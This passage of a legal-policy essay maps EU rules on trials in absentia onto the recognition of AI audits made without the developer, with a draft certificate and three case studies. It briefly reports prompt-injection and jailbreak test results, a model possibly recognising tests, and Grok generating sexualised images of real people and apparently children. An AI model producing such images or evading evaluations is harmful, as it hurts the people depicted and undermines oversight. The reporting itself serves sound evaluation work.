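The defendant in *Kachev* had disobeyed an order to stay at home. A developer of a general-purpose model is in a comparable position only if the law obliges it to cooperate, and the AI Act mainly requires cooperation with the Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information needed to check whether the developer complies with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that receives such a request therefore knows what is required and what the penalties are.

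Article 101 lets the Commission fine developers that intentionally or negligently fail to answer such a request, or that refuse access for an evaluation. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Negligence is enough for a fine, whereas *Stangalov* requires deliberate evasion before a defendant loses the right to a new trial. A developer that misses a deadline through poor organisation may deserve a fine, but an authority should not refuse it a fresh examination for that reason alone, because missing the deadline does not show that it was trying to avoid scrutiny.

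These duties do not extend to outside auditors, so a developer can refuse a campaign group's request for a model's training records without breaching Article 91. The group can give its findings to the AI Office, which can request the records itself, and the developer would breach a legal duty if it refused that request.

A fine punishes the refusal but does not show whether the model is dangerous. EU trade law has a stronger remedy. Under Regulation (EU) 2016/1036 on dumped imports, the Commission can decide on the facts available if an exporter withholds necessary information, and the result may be worse for the exporter than if it had cooperated. The Commission must tell companies about these consequences.

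The AI Act appears to have no equivalent rule for model developers. A receiving authority could still adopt a narrow version where the developer has a legal duty to answer. Suppose an audit finds a 6% failure rate and the developer says its server logs would show a wrong setting. If the developer then ignores a binding request for those logs, despite a warning, the authority can reject that objection and rely on the auditor's figure, but it should not assume that the logs would have shown a higher rate, such as 10%.

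## The certificate and the discretion to refuse

Notice, representation and the offer of a retest help a receiving authority only if it can find out about them. European courts have the same difficulty. A judge in Amsterdam deciding whether to surrender someone to Poland relies mainly on section (d) of the arrest warrant form to learn about the defendant's absence from the Polish trial.

### Section (d) of the arrest warrant form

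The issuing authority first states whether the person appeared at the trial. If the person did not appear, the Council of the European Union's form has five boxes, two for notice and one for each of the other conditions in Article 4a.

| Box | What the issuing authority confirms | What it must add |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1a | An official summoned the person in person and gave the warning about absence | The date of the summons |
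| 3.1b | The person received official information in another way, and the warning | An explanation |
| 3.2 | A lawyer with a mandate defended the person | An explanation |
| 3.3 | The person received the judgment and accepted it, or let the deadline for a retrial pass | The date of receipt and an explanation |
| 3.4 | The person will receive the judgment after surrender and can then ask for a retrial | The number of days for asking |

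According to the preamble, a completed section is an assurance that "should be sufficient" for the other state to act. An authority that ticks box 3.4 does not have to explain its answer, because the box is a promise about the future. Box 3.1a requires no explanation either, because a summons in person is supposed to be a simple fact, though a line for explanation would expose authorities that tick the box wrongly.

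The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision of 13 June 2002 on the European arrest warrant* (2002) requires the executing authority to request more information urgently if it has too little to decide. The authority may set a deadline for the reply. It should normally decide within 60 days of the arrest, with a possible extension of 30 days. The CJEU regards requests for more information as a last resort. If one request does not produce the necessary assurances, the executing authority may refuse the warrant without asking again.

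Brodersen and colleagues describe a Belgian warrant from September 2017 that used the form the 2009 reform had replaced. It said that the convicted person could still "oppose" the judgment. The Dutch authorities asked what that meant, and the Belgians sent the text of a provision from their code. The Dutch asked again, because the provision did not show whether a new hearing would re-examine the facts. The Belgians eventually confirmed that the standard wording of box 3.4 applied, and the Dutch surrendered the person. A tick on the current form would probably have made both requests unnecessary.

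### The Amsterdam figures

The District Court of Amsterdam decides all contested arrest warrants in the Netherlands. In 2017 it ruled on 179 warrants to enforce sentences, and in 121 of them the person had missed at least one trial. The Dutch authorities sought more information about the absence in 92 of those 121 cases (76%). The court refused 41 of the 121 warrants wholly or partly because of the absence (34%). It refused seven of the other 58 warrants wholly or partly (12%).

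Brodersen and colleagues mainly blame how people complete the form. Some issuing authorities leave section (d) blank, tick every box or rewrite the standard text. Others translate the form themselves, although official versions exist in almost every EU language. Polish authorities sometimes changed the "trial resulting in the decision" to the trial at which the court pronounced judgment, which may be a different hearing. Governments also contributed by adopting the 2009 rules late or in different ways.

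Executing authorities also ask for too much information. British courts, then still part of the system, sent a standard list of twelve questions, some irrelevant to the case. A Dutch expert said that issuing authorities tend to take any question as a sign of distrust.

The report also attributes delays to these problems, but its figures only partly support this. The court missed the 60-day limit in 82% of the 92 cases with a request about absence, and in 84% of the other 87. Requests may have contributed more to the longest delays, since 16% of the cases with a request took more than 90 days, compared with 8% of the others.

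The 34% is a poor guide to Europe as a whole. Between 2012 and 2016, the court's yearly share ranged from 12% to 24%, so 2017 was unusually high. The figures leave out people who agreed to be surrendered. Dutch law at the time also obliged the court to refuse if no condition applied, while other states let their courts decide. The comparison with the other 58 warrants is loose too, because the seven refusals among them had nothing to do with absence. The research project grew out of the Amsterdam court's frustrations, and the court's legal adviser was one of the report's three authors.

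The researchers could not test the pattern in the other five countries they studied because the records there were too fragmentary. Ireland and Hungary also had mandatory refusal and a single central court, yet reported no difficulties with box 3.4. Ireland and Hungary may have seen fewer cases. Ireland received 402 warrants between 2004 and 2015, while the Netherlands received 901 in 2015 alone.

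The 76% figure is more useful to anyone designing a form for AI audits, because a form is not collecting the right facts if a specialist court has to ask for more in three cases out of four. The experts advise anyone asking questions to identify the unclear entry, say what is missing and explain why it matters, and this applies to audits too. "On what date did the developer confirm receipt?" will get a better answer than "Please describe your engagement with the developer."

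### Which stage of a criminal case counts

A criminal case may involve several hearings, and the defendant may attend only some of them. Article 4a applies to absence from the "trial resulting in the decision", so the authorities must first agree on which trial that is.

Tadas Tupikas attended his first trial in Lithuania and was sentenced to a year and four months in prison. He appealed and lost. The arrest warrant did not state whether he had attended the appeal, so the Amsterdam court asked the CJEU whether his attendance there mattered. The CJEU held that it did, because the appeal court had re-examined the facts and the law and given the final ruling on guilt and sentence, even though it left the sentence unchanged.

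Article 4a does not apply to a defendant who missed the first trial but attended a full appeal, because the appeal can repair the earlier unfairness. The CJEU reasoned that surrender would take much longer if every earlier stage counted as well.

Decisions made after the conviction are harder to classify. If a court merely activates a suspended sentence, the hearing does not count, because the length and type of the sentence stay the same. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-798/23 [Abbottly]* (2025) was less obvious. A Latvian court sentenced a man known as SH to four years and nine months in prison, followed by three years of police supervision. After his release he failed to report to the police and was fined twice. The police then asked a court to convert the rest of his supervision into prison time. The summons came back undelivered, and the court sentenced him in his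 absence to another year and a day.

Latvian law fixed the length of the new sentence at one day in prison for every two days of supervision left. Ireland's Supreme Court therefore leaned towards treating the decision to convert the supervision as only enforcing the old sentence. The CJEU disagreed, because the Latvian court could choose whether to convert the supervision, and because the prison term punished SH's failure to report, long after his original crimes. He should have had the chance to argue against it, so the conversion hearing was a "trial resulting in the decision".

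### Which test run counts

AI audits also have stages. An auditor may run a pilot, correct the settings, run the main test and later rescore some answers. If the developer advised on the pilot but heard nothing about the main test, the auditor cannot truthfully say that the developer took part in the audit that produced the result. But if the developer took part in a complete retest, its absence from the first test no longer matters.

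The relevant test run is the last full one that the auditor's conclusion is based on. If the auditor pooled two runs to calculate a failure rate, both count, and the developer should have had a chance to respond to each.

Converting 30 failures in 500 answers into a rate of 6% is arithmetic, so the auditor need not notify the developer again. Rescoring the same 500 answers under a stricter definition of a harmful reply involves judgement, so the developer should see the new result even though nobody has queried the chatbot again.

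*Abbottly* is a useful guide when an old test leads to a new sanction. Suppose a certification scheme passes a chatbot on the condition that its developer report failures every month. The developer misses two reports, and the scheme withdraws the pass. The original test is still good evidence about the chatbot, but the withdrawal depends on the missed reports, and the scheme should hear the developer about them before it withdraws the pass.

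Unlike an appeal, a later test does not always replace an earlier one, because it may cover a newer version or use fewer prompts. The auditor could therefore choose whichever run looks worst. To prevent this, the certificate should list every run on the version audited and explain why any run later than the one the auditor relied on does not count.

### Two limits on the executing authority

*Melloni* sets the first limit. Once a warrant shows that one of the listed conditions applies, the executing authority may not refuse it because of the defendant's absence, or demand anything further for that reason, such as the retrial Spain wanted for Melloni. Brodersen and colleagues describe this closed list as a compromise in which states with demanding standards got a high common level of protection in return for giving up the power to insist on their own.

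The second limit is that national law may not make refusal automatic when no condition applies, as the CJEU held in *Höldermann* and *Khuzdar*, both decided on 21 May 2026. The executing authority must be free to weigh all the circumstances, and may recognise the judgment if the defendant's rights of defence were nevertheless respected.

In *Höldermann*, SO objected when the German authorities tried to enforce the Polish sentence that he had asked to serve in Germany. German law required refusal unless a listed condition applied. Kanstinger reports that a Berlin appeal court thought SO's conduct counted in favour of enforcement but saw no way to take it into account. The CJEU said the Berlin court could consider both his conduct and his request.

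*Khuzdar* concerned a man whom a Slovak court had sentenced to five years in prison. He asked Italy to refuse to surrender him and let him serve the sentence in Italy. Italian law set stricter conditions for enforcing the sentence there than for surrendering him. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the conditions on absence were the same for both and that, if none applied, the Italian court must still have a choice.

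Both rulings interpret the law on transferring prison sentences, but they rely on earlier decisions about Article 4a, under which an authority also "may" refuse. Under Ireland's law on arrest warrants, a person "shall not be surrendered" unless the warrant contains the required information, so that law looks open to the same objection.

Two cases from the European Court of Human Rights, both cited by Brodersen and colleagues, suggest how to weigh the circumstances. In *Di Silvio v. Italy* (2015), the defendant had sent in a medical certificate to have his appeal hearing postponed, so he knew the original date. The Court expected him to ask his lawyer whether the hearing had been postponed, and to what date. In *Gaga v. Romania* (2008), two courts had cleared the defendant of murder before a third convicted him in his absence. The third court had sent the summons to his former wife, who had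 already told the authorities that he no longer lived with her. He might have guessed that prosecutors would appeal again, but that was not enough to show that he had given up his right to attend.

There are probably also cases where an authority has no discretion and must refuse. Brodersen and colleagues argue that this is so when the person never gave up the right to attend and cannot get a fresh hearing.

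### A draft certificate

No official certificate exists for an audit made without the developer, but parts of one do, including the tick boxes in section (d). The laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires a test report to identify the item, the method and the dates, and to include a statement that the results apply only to the items tested. AEF-1 covers the evaluator's access and independence, and the network of AI institutes wants evaluators to state their uncertainty.

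Brodersen and colleagues have also proposed a better version of section (d). Issuing authorities would give the dates of the hearings and say how far each dealt with the merits. They would leave a box empty if only part of its statement is true, and would have space to explain why surrender would still be fair. The draft below uses all of these ideas. The auditor completes one certificate for each finding, so that an authority can accept one finding and reject another. The example entries come from the invented phishing audit, and their dates are also invented.

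| Field | What the auditor enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor | Name, owner, funders, and anyone outside the team who could change the report | A university team with a public research grant; nobody |
| 2. Item tested | Product, version, and how the auditor reached it | Chatbot, March version, through the developer's paid service |
| 3. Finding | One sentence, limited to what the test measured | It wrote a phishing email in response to 6% of plain English requests |
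| 4. Deciding run | Dates, number of prompts, result and margin of error | 2 to 4 March 2026; 30 of 500; 4.2% to 8.4% |
| 5. Other runs | Every other run on this version, with its result | Pilot on 1 March; 2 of 40 |
| 6. Method | Access, settings, source of the prompts, and who checked the scoring | Black-box access; default settings; random draw; two people read all failures and 100 passes |
| 7. Weak points | Whether better testing could reverse the finding, and whether the model could recognise the test | More effort would probably raise the rate; recognition not measured |
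| 8. Developer's part | What the developer contributed, and to which run | Nothing |
| 9. Condition | One box from A to E | C |
| 10. Facts behind the box | Who received what, when, and how the auditor knows | Head of security confirmed receipt of the report and retest offer on 8 April; no request by 8 May |
| 11. Developer's comments | The full text, or "none received" | None received |
| 12. Earlier decisions | Any authority that has accepted or refused this finding, with its reasons | None |
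| 13. Signature | A named person, who promises to report any error found later | Head of the team |

The boxes in field 9 adapt those in section (d):

- **A.** The developer received the findings at least 21 days before they were due to take effect, with a warning about silence.
- **B.** A representative whom the developer had authorised received the findings and the data in time, and answered for it.
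- **C.** The developer received the final report and an offer of a retest, and accepted the result in writing or let the deadline pass.
- **D.** The developer has not yet received the report, but a named organisation will send it and has agreed to run a retest on request.
- **E.** None of these applies, and the auditor explains why relying on the finding would still be fair.

Field 10 is compulsory for every box, unlike the explanation in section (d). An auditor's promise of a retest also needs more support than a court's promise of a retrial, so box D requires the name of the organisation that will run the retest. Even then, the authority should normally wait for the retest, or for the deadline to pass, before it treats an adverse finding as settled.

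The auditor should attach the full report, because a page cannot hold 500 prompts. The page lets an official see within a few minutes what is missing. The official can then send the auditor one precise request, with a deadline of perhaps ten working days, and decide based on whatever comes back.

### Whether the list should be closed

A closed list in the sense of *Melloni* would stop an authority from asking for more once box A, B or C applied. Auditors could then plan their work to meet the list. A closed list would also prevent a regulator that disliked a finding from inventing a new objection to the developer's absence. Without one, a developer could hope to defeat any audit by staying away and later complaining that it was absent.

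But Article 4a can be a closed list because it has to deal only with the defendant's absence, since EU states already trust one another's courts to weigh evidence. Nobody can yet trust AI auditors in the same way. Audit methods also change quickly, and a list of evidence requirements written a few years ago might well have omitted a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, which can now make a favourable result worthless.

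The list should therefore be exhaustive about the developer's participation but leave the authority free to assess the evidence. If box A, B or C applies, the authority should not reject an adverse finding because the developer was absent. It can still reject the finding if, for example, the auditor used a reseller's copy or misread the answers. No box should be enough for a favourable finding, since the developer has no reason to contest it.

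Regulators could abuse this division. A regulator that wanted to avoid an awkward finding could call the evidence unreliable without the developer's server logs, when its real objection is still that the developer was absent. Regulators should have to state their specific doubt and accept any evidence that resolves it. For example, if a regulator suspects that a backup model gave some of the answers, repeating the test with the backup switched off may resolve the doubt as well as the logs would. Sometimes only the developer's records can resolve it, as with an accusation of negligence, and the regulator is then right to withhold recognition on that point.

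The list should stay open, as *Höldermann* and *Khuzdar* require for criminal judgments. Suppose an anonymous developer whom nobody can reach has uploaded a model, and two unconnected laboratories get the same result from the same files. Only box E applies, but refusing to rely on the finding would protect nobody. A developer that asked for three more weeks, got them and never wrote again is also in a weak position, much like Di Silvio. The authority should give written reasons whenever it relies on box E. It should not use the box if the auditor could easily have told the developer but did not, because the authority can still write to the developer itself.

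No common court would enforce any of this, so a regulator that published the list would mainly be binding itself. A developer or auditor could still point to the list if the regulator later departed from it without explanation.

### What a refusal means elsewhere

When a court refuses to execute an arrest warrant under Article 4a, the conviction remains valid in the state that convicted the person, and police in another country can still arrest them on the same warrant. The executing authority must give reasons for its refusal. Brodersen and colleagues point out that the issuing authority can then correct the defect and send a new warrant, even to the state that refused the first one. For example, if the first warrant lacked proof that a relative had passed on the summons, the second can supply it.

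If nobody can correct the defect, the convicted person may escape punishment by staying in the refusing state. That state cannot simply take over the sentence, because the law on transferring sentences sets nearly the same conditions for trials held in the person's absence. It might be able to hold its own trial under a Council of Europe convention, but only fourteen EU states had ratified the convention by 2019.

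An authority's refusal to rely on an AI audit should likewise apply only to that authority and to the use it was considering. If a school keeps a chatbot because nobody told the developer about the audit's findings, the school has not found the chatbot safe, and the developer should not advertise the decision as if it had. The audit can stay on file and may still justify an inquiry. The auditor can notify the developer, wait for a reply and submit a new certificate.

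The weight a refusal deserves in other countries depends on the reason for it. If the authority refused because a notice was missing, the refusal matters only until someone sends one. If it found that the auditor had tested the wrong model, every other recipient of the audit needs to know, because the audit's finding is just as wrong in their countries. The authority should therefore publish its reasons in enough detail to distinguish a fault in the procedure from a fault in the evidence, and tell any other authority it knows has the report.

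Field 12 covers the opposite danger, that an auditor takes a bad report from one regulator to the next until one accepts it. A regulator that learns of an earlier refusal need not refuse too, but it should check whether the auditor has dealt with the reason for that refusal. It should be just as cautious about an earlier acceptance, because if nine authorities copied the decision of a tenth, only one would have examined the evidence.

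## Three audits put through the conditions

No auditor has used the draft certificate yet, but an official can try to fill it in from documents auditors have already published. The cases below are a US government test of a Chinese model, several outside counts of sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok, and an Italian order against DeepSeek. The Italian order is a regulatory decision rather than a model test, but it is instructive because DeepSeek replied to the regulator mainly to deny that the law applied to it, and other AI companies may do the same.

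### GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how the US institute downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers.

CAISI ran a compressed 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its customers. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI followed the developer's recommended settings and reproduced some of the developer's published results, two in this case. It also used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. By publishing good instructions, a developer can evidently make an audit much more accurate.

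CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI compared the models using item response theory, a method from exam design that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty should solve it half the time.

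GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions, against 90.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 41.7% against Claude Opus 4.8's 60.7%. The two findings need separate certificates because a single ability score would hide this large difference between subjects.

The security results were also mixed. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 through instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries or documents. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. With only ten tasks, the refusal rate on similar ones could be as high as about 26%, but better testing could not change what the model did in those ten. The hijacking result is less certain, because GLM-5.2 withstood fewer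 rounds of attacks tailored to it than the American closed models did.

CAISI added no filters for the safeguard tests, because someone who downloads the model would not have them by default. Z.ai may use filters on its own service, and CAISI warns that tests there could give different results. The report is therefore more useful to a hospital that plans to run GLM-5.2 itself than to a regulator investigating Z.ai's chatbot.

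CAISI lists only two sources, its own tests and Z.ai's published results. It mentions no notice to Z.ai, no reply and no offer of a retest, so boxes A to D on the certificate stay empty. Box E would be a poor substitute, because Z.ai is listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and is easy to contact. The receiving authority can fix this by sending Z.ai the findings, giving it 21 days to respond and warning it what will happen if it doesn't.

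Anyone can download the weights and retest them, but PortBench, the hijacking test and the safeguard questions are private. Secrecy helps keep test questions out of training data. It also stops Z.ai from reproducing the PortBench result, which CAISI used to dispute the company's claim that GLM-5.2 codes at a level between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI could let an independent laboratory run the private tests under a confidentiality agreement.

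The choice of benchmarks also needs an explanation. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, it said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not chosen them for their results. The GLM-5.2 report makes no such statement, and its main table includes a test of software attacks instead of one on abstract reasoning. There may be a good reason for this, but the authority should ask for it. The authority should also record which copy of the report it received, because the cover is dated 8 July but the text gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July.

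The institute's position in the Commerce Department is a more serious concern. In September 2025 it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

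The GLM-5.2 report is more measured. It concludes that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and probably harder to hijack than the others. Lutnick would have had little reason to want either conclusion, so both deserve more trust than the adverse findings. An unconnected organisation should try to replicate those.

No foreign authority appears to have relied on the report. On the scale of effects, the report could support an inquiry and a demand that Z.ai respond. An authority could treat the adverse findings as settled only after notifying Z.ai and having the private tests independently repeated.

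### Counting the images that Grok posted

Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly through an account on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Outsiders could count the results without sending Grok any prompts, so there was no test for Grok to detect and no auditor's account for xAI to single out.

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published for the European non-profit AI Forensics, gave the first large count. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) gave the New York Times' own figures and those of the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had also tested ten chatbots.

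| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, drawn at random |
| What it counted | People in minimal clothing | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3 million |

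All three used AI models to sort the images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives CCDH's count as 12,995 of 20,000, so random sampling adds only about 0.7 percentage points of error. Definitions matter much more. CCDH counted people in revealing clothing such as swimwear, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify. None of the counts could show whether the people pictured had consented, which is often the legal question.

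The figures for children need particular care. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen it. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. A manual check of those images found that 30 showed young women or girls in minimal clothing. An official who took the 2% as the share of images that sexualised minors would overstate that share more than tenfold.

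Bouchaud also checked 100 images by hand to confirm the main results. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the check alone cannot establish that the share was above half.

There is little sign that anyone gave the company proper notice of the findings. Bouchaud mentions no contact with xAI or X. Conger and colleagues asked both for comment and got no response. xAI answered an email from the news agency AFP about CCDH's findings with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies," according to an AFP story carried by Space Daily.

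Grok posted an apology on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls, but a chatbot's output is not evidence of what its developer knows. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) lists a public warning by Musk on 3 January to people using Grok to make illegal content, which is better evidence. X then restricted image generation to paying users within a week. The company clearly knew about the problem by then, though not necessarily about the counts.

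Auditors also had reasons to be wary of X. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its collection of data from X. The suit failed, but an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked similar research by AlgorithmWatch, another non-profit.

Outsiders can no longer retest Grok as it was in December. AI Forensics found that by 13 and 14 January the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, but that is a separate finding about a changed product. Someone could still recount saved images under an agreed definition, but an auditor cannot freely keep or share possible child abuse images. AI Forensics sent suspected material from a later check of Grok to French regulators and an authorised reporting organisation.

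Several authorities used the counts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) cited "one analysis" of 20,000 images, with figures that match AI Forensics', and gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing. A week later, 35 attorneys general demanded further action. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026) cited a different analysis, which found about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour. Neither announcement named its source, which makes the figures harder for xAI to check.

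The counts were strong enough to justify opening an inquiry and demanding an answer. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January, but according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, it saw no need for immediate measures because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters. An authority would have needed a test of the product as it was at that point to impose a provisional measure.

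### A fresh test in the Amsterdam court

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against online sexual abuse, ran such a test. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) sets out the correspondence that followed. Offlimits wrote to the companies behind Grok and X on 4 February and initially received no response. On 6 March, after Offlimits had begun proceedings, the companies' lawyers said their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still allowed non-consensual intimate images of real people or sexual images of children.

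At a meeting three days later, Offlimits said its tests showed otherwise but gave no details. The lawyers asked for the account, the tool, the exact prompts, the dates and the results. An auditor should include all of these in its notice anyway, except the account, which the companies could have singled out. Offlimits sent examples on 11 March, and the hearing took place the next day.

One example was a video, made on the day of the meeting, in which Grok undressed a real man from a photograph. The companies did not dispute that Grok had failed to check whether he consented. A single video is enough to refute a claim that Grok never does this, though not to show how often it does. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026), the decision depended on whether reasonable doubt remained about the safeguards. The court also saw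 a contradiction in the companies' defence, which argued both that their measures prevented child abuse images and that nobody could guarantee full compliance.

The Amsterdam District Court listed CCDH's estimate among the facts, but the estimate covered early January, so it could not show whether the later safeguards worked. The court banned the practices. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the penalty for non-compliance is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

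An authority elsewhere could rely on this test more readily than on the counts, because lawyers with a mandate had contested it before a judge. Box B on the certificate would still be doubtful, because although the companies had known about the complaint for five weeks, their lawyers had the examples for only a day, which is hardly enough to compare them with server records.

### DeepSeek's reply to the Italian regulator

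On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to two DeepSeek companies about their chatbot service. According to Garante Privacy's *IA*, the Garante asked which personal data they collected, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. The companies had 20 days to answer, according to the Italian news site QuotidianoPiù (2025).

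According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), the companies answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores and were not subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The Garante checked and found that the app had gone, but that the website still worked and existing users could log in. On 30 January it declared the processing unlawful and ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect.

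The Garante's evidence was DeepSeek's privacy policy, website and reply, most of which another authority could have checked in an afternoon. The policy was only in English, did not give a legal basis for each use of data and said that DeepSeek stored the data in China. The companies had not appointed a representative in the EU. Because the Garante did not test a model, there is no sample, failure rate or elicitation to assess.

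These findings concern DeepSeek's own service. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' data to the company, so the order is not a reason to reject the model.

DeepSeek resembled a defendant who comes to court only to contest its jurisdiction, so it was not absent in the sense of Article 4a. Under the Brussels I Recast Regulation, appearing for that purpose does not count as accepting the court's jurisdiction. A regulator should likewise treat a reply that only contests jurisdiction as proof that the company received the notice, but not as an admission that the findings are right. It should decide whether its law applies before it considers the findings.

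The Garante first decided whether the GDPR applied to DeepSeek. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU, but merely having a website that Europeans can open is not enough. DeepSeek's statement that it had removed its app from Italian stores was useful evidence against it, because the app must have been available there before.

The timing is harder to defend, because the Garante acted two days into a 20-day period. It called DeepSeek's reply wholly insufficient in its press release on the order, *Artificial Intelligence* (Garante Privacy, 2025). An urgent restriction was reasonable, because a company that denies the law applies may never send a fuller answer. But the Garante also declared breaches of seven articles of the GDPR while it was still investigating, and those findings could have waited for the deadline. The order also dates the privacy policy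 5 December 2025, ten months in the future, presumably a slip for 2024. DeepSeek could have corrected this if it had seen a draft.

The companies could challenge the order in an Italian court within 60 days. They could get a fresh hearing this way, although they had to comply with the order in the meantime.

The order did not bind authorities in other countries. DeepSeek had no office in the EU, so the GDPR's system of a single lead authority did not apply, and other regulators made their own inquiries. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it transferred data to China. South Korea's regulator had new downloads suspended in February 2025. DeepSeek appointed a local representative there and changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April. So its refusal to engage in Italy was a poor guide to how it would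 treat other authorities.

The Italian order gave those regulators good grounds to open an inquiry and question DeepSeek. Before going further, they needed to check the current service and give the company time to answer on the substance.

### How often companies respond to outside findings

Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three colleagues have studied what companies do about outside evaluations. Their Belfer Center paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own published safety frameworks.

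Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a measure, such as a model change or new safeguard, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

That definition is strict. X restricted Grok's image generation within days of AI Forensics' first report, but the change would not count as a response if X did not credit an outside finding. The study also cannot detect repairs that companies made privately. The share of findings that companies actually ignored is therefore probably below 86%. The figure also depends on the researchers' judgement of what was proportionate, and it does not separate audits made with the developer's participation from those made without it.

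Even so, a receiving authority should not infer much from a developer's silence. If most serious findings get no public response, silence is weak evidence about whether a particular finding is right. Developers have also had little reason to expect consequences unless someone warns them. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

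### The cases side by side

The Grok column covers the three counts but not Offlimits' later test. The row on effects shows the strongest use another authority could have made of each document as it stood.

| | GLM-5.2 test | Grok image counts | Italian order on DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A US government institute | A newspaper and two non-profits | A data protection authority |
| Access | Downloaded weights | Public posts | Website, privacy policy and the company's reply |
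| Method and sample | Nine capability benchmarks, plus security and safeguard tests | 20,000 to 525,000 images, sorted by AI | Legal review, with no model test |
| Main result | Behind the leading US models overall; no refusals in ten attack-building tasks | 41% to 65% of images, depending on the definition | Breaches of seven GDPR articles |
| Notice and reply | None mentioned | Journalists asked for comment; no substantive reply | The company replied that the law did not apply |
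| Fresh examination | Possible, but key tests are private | A recount of saved images only | A court challenge within 60 days |
| Use by others | None apparent | US attorneys general and a Dutch court cited outside counts | Other regulators made their own inquiries |
| Strongest effect | Require Z.ai to answer | Require xAI and X to answer | Require DeepSeek to answer |
| What was missing | Notice, and an independent repeat of the private tests | Proof of consent and age, and a test of the current product | Time to reply, and any evidence about the models |
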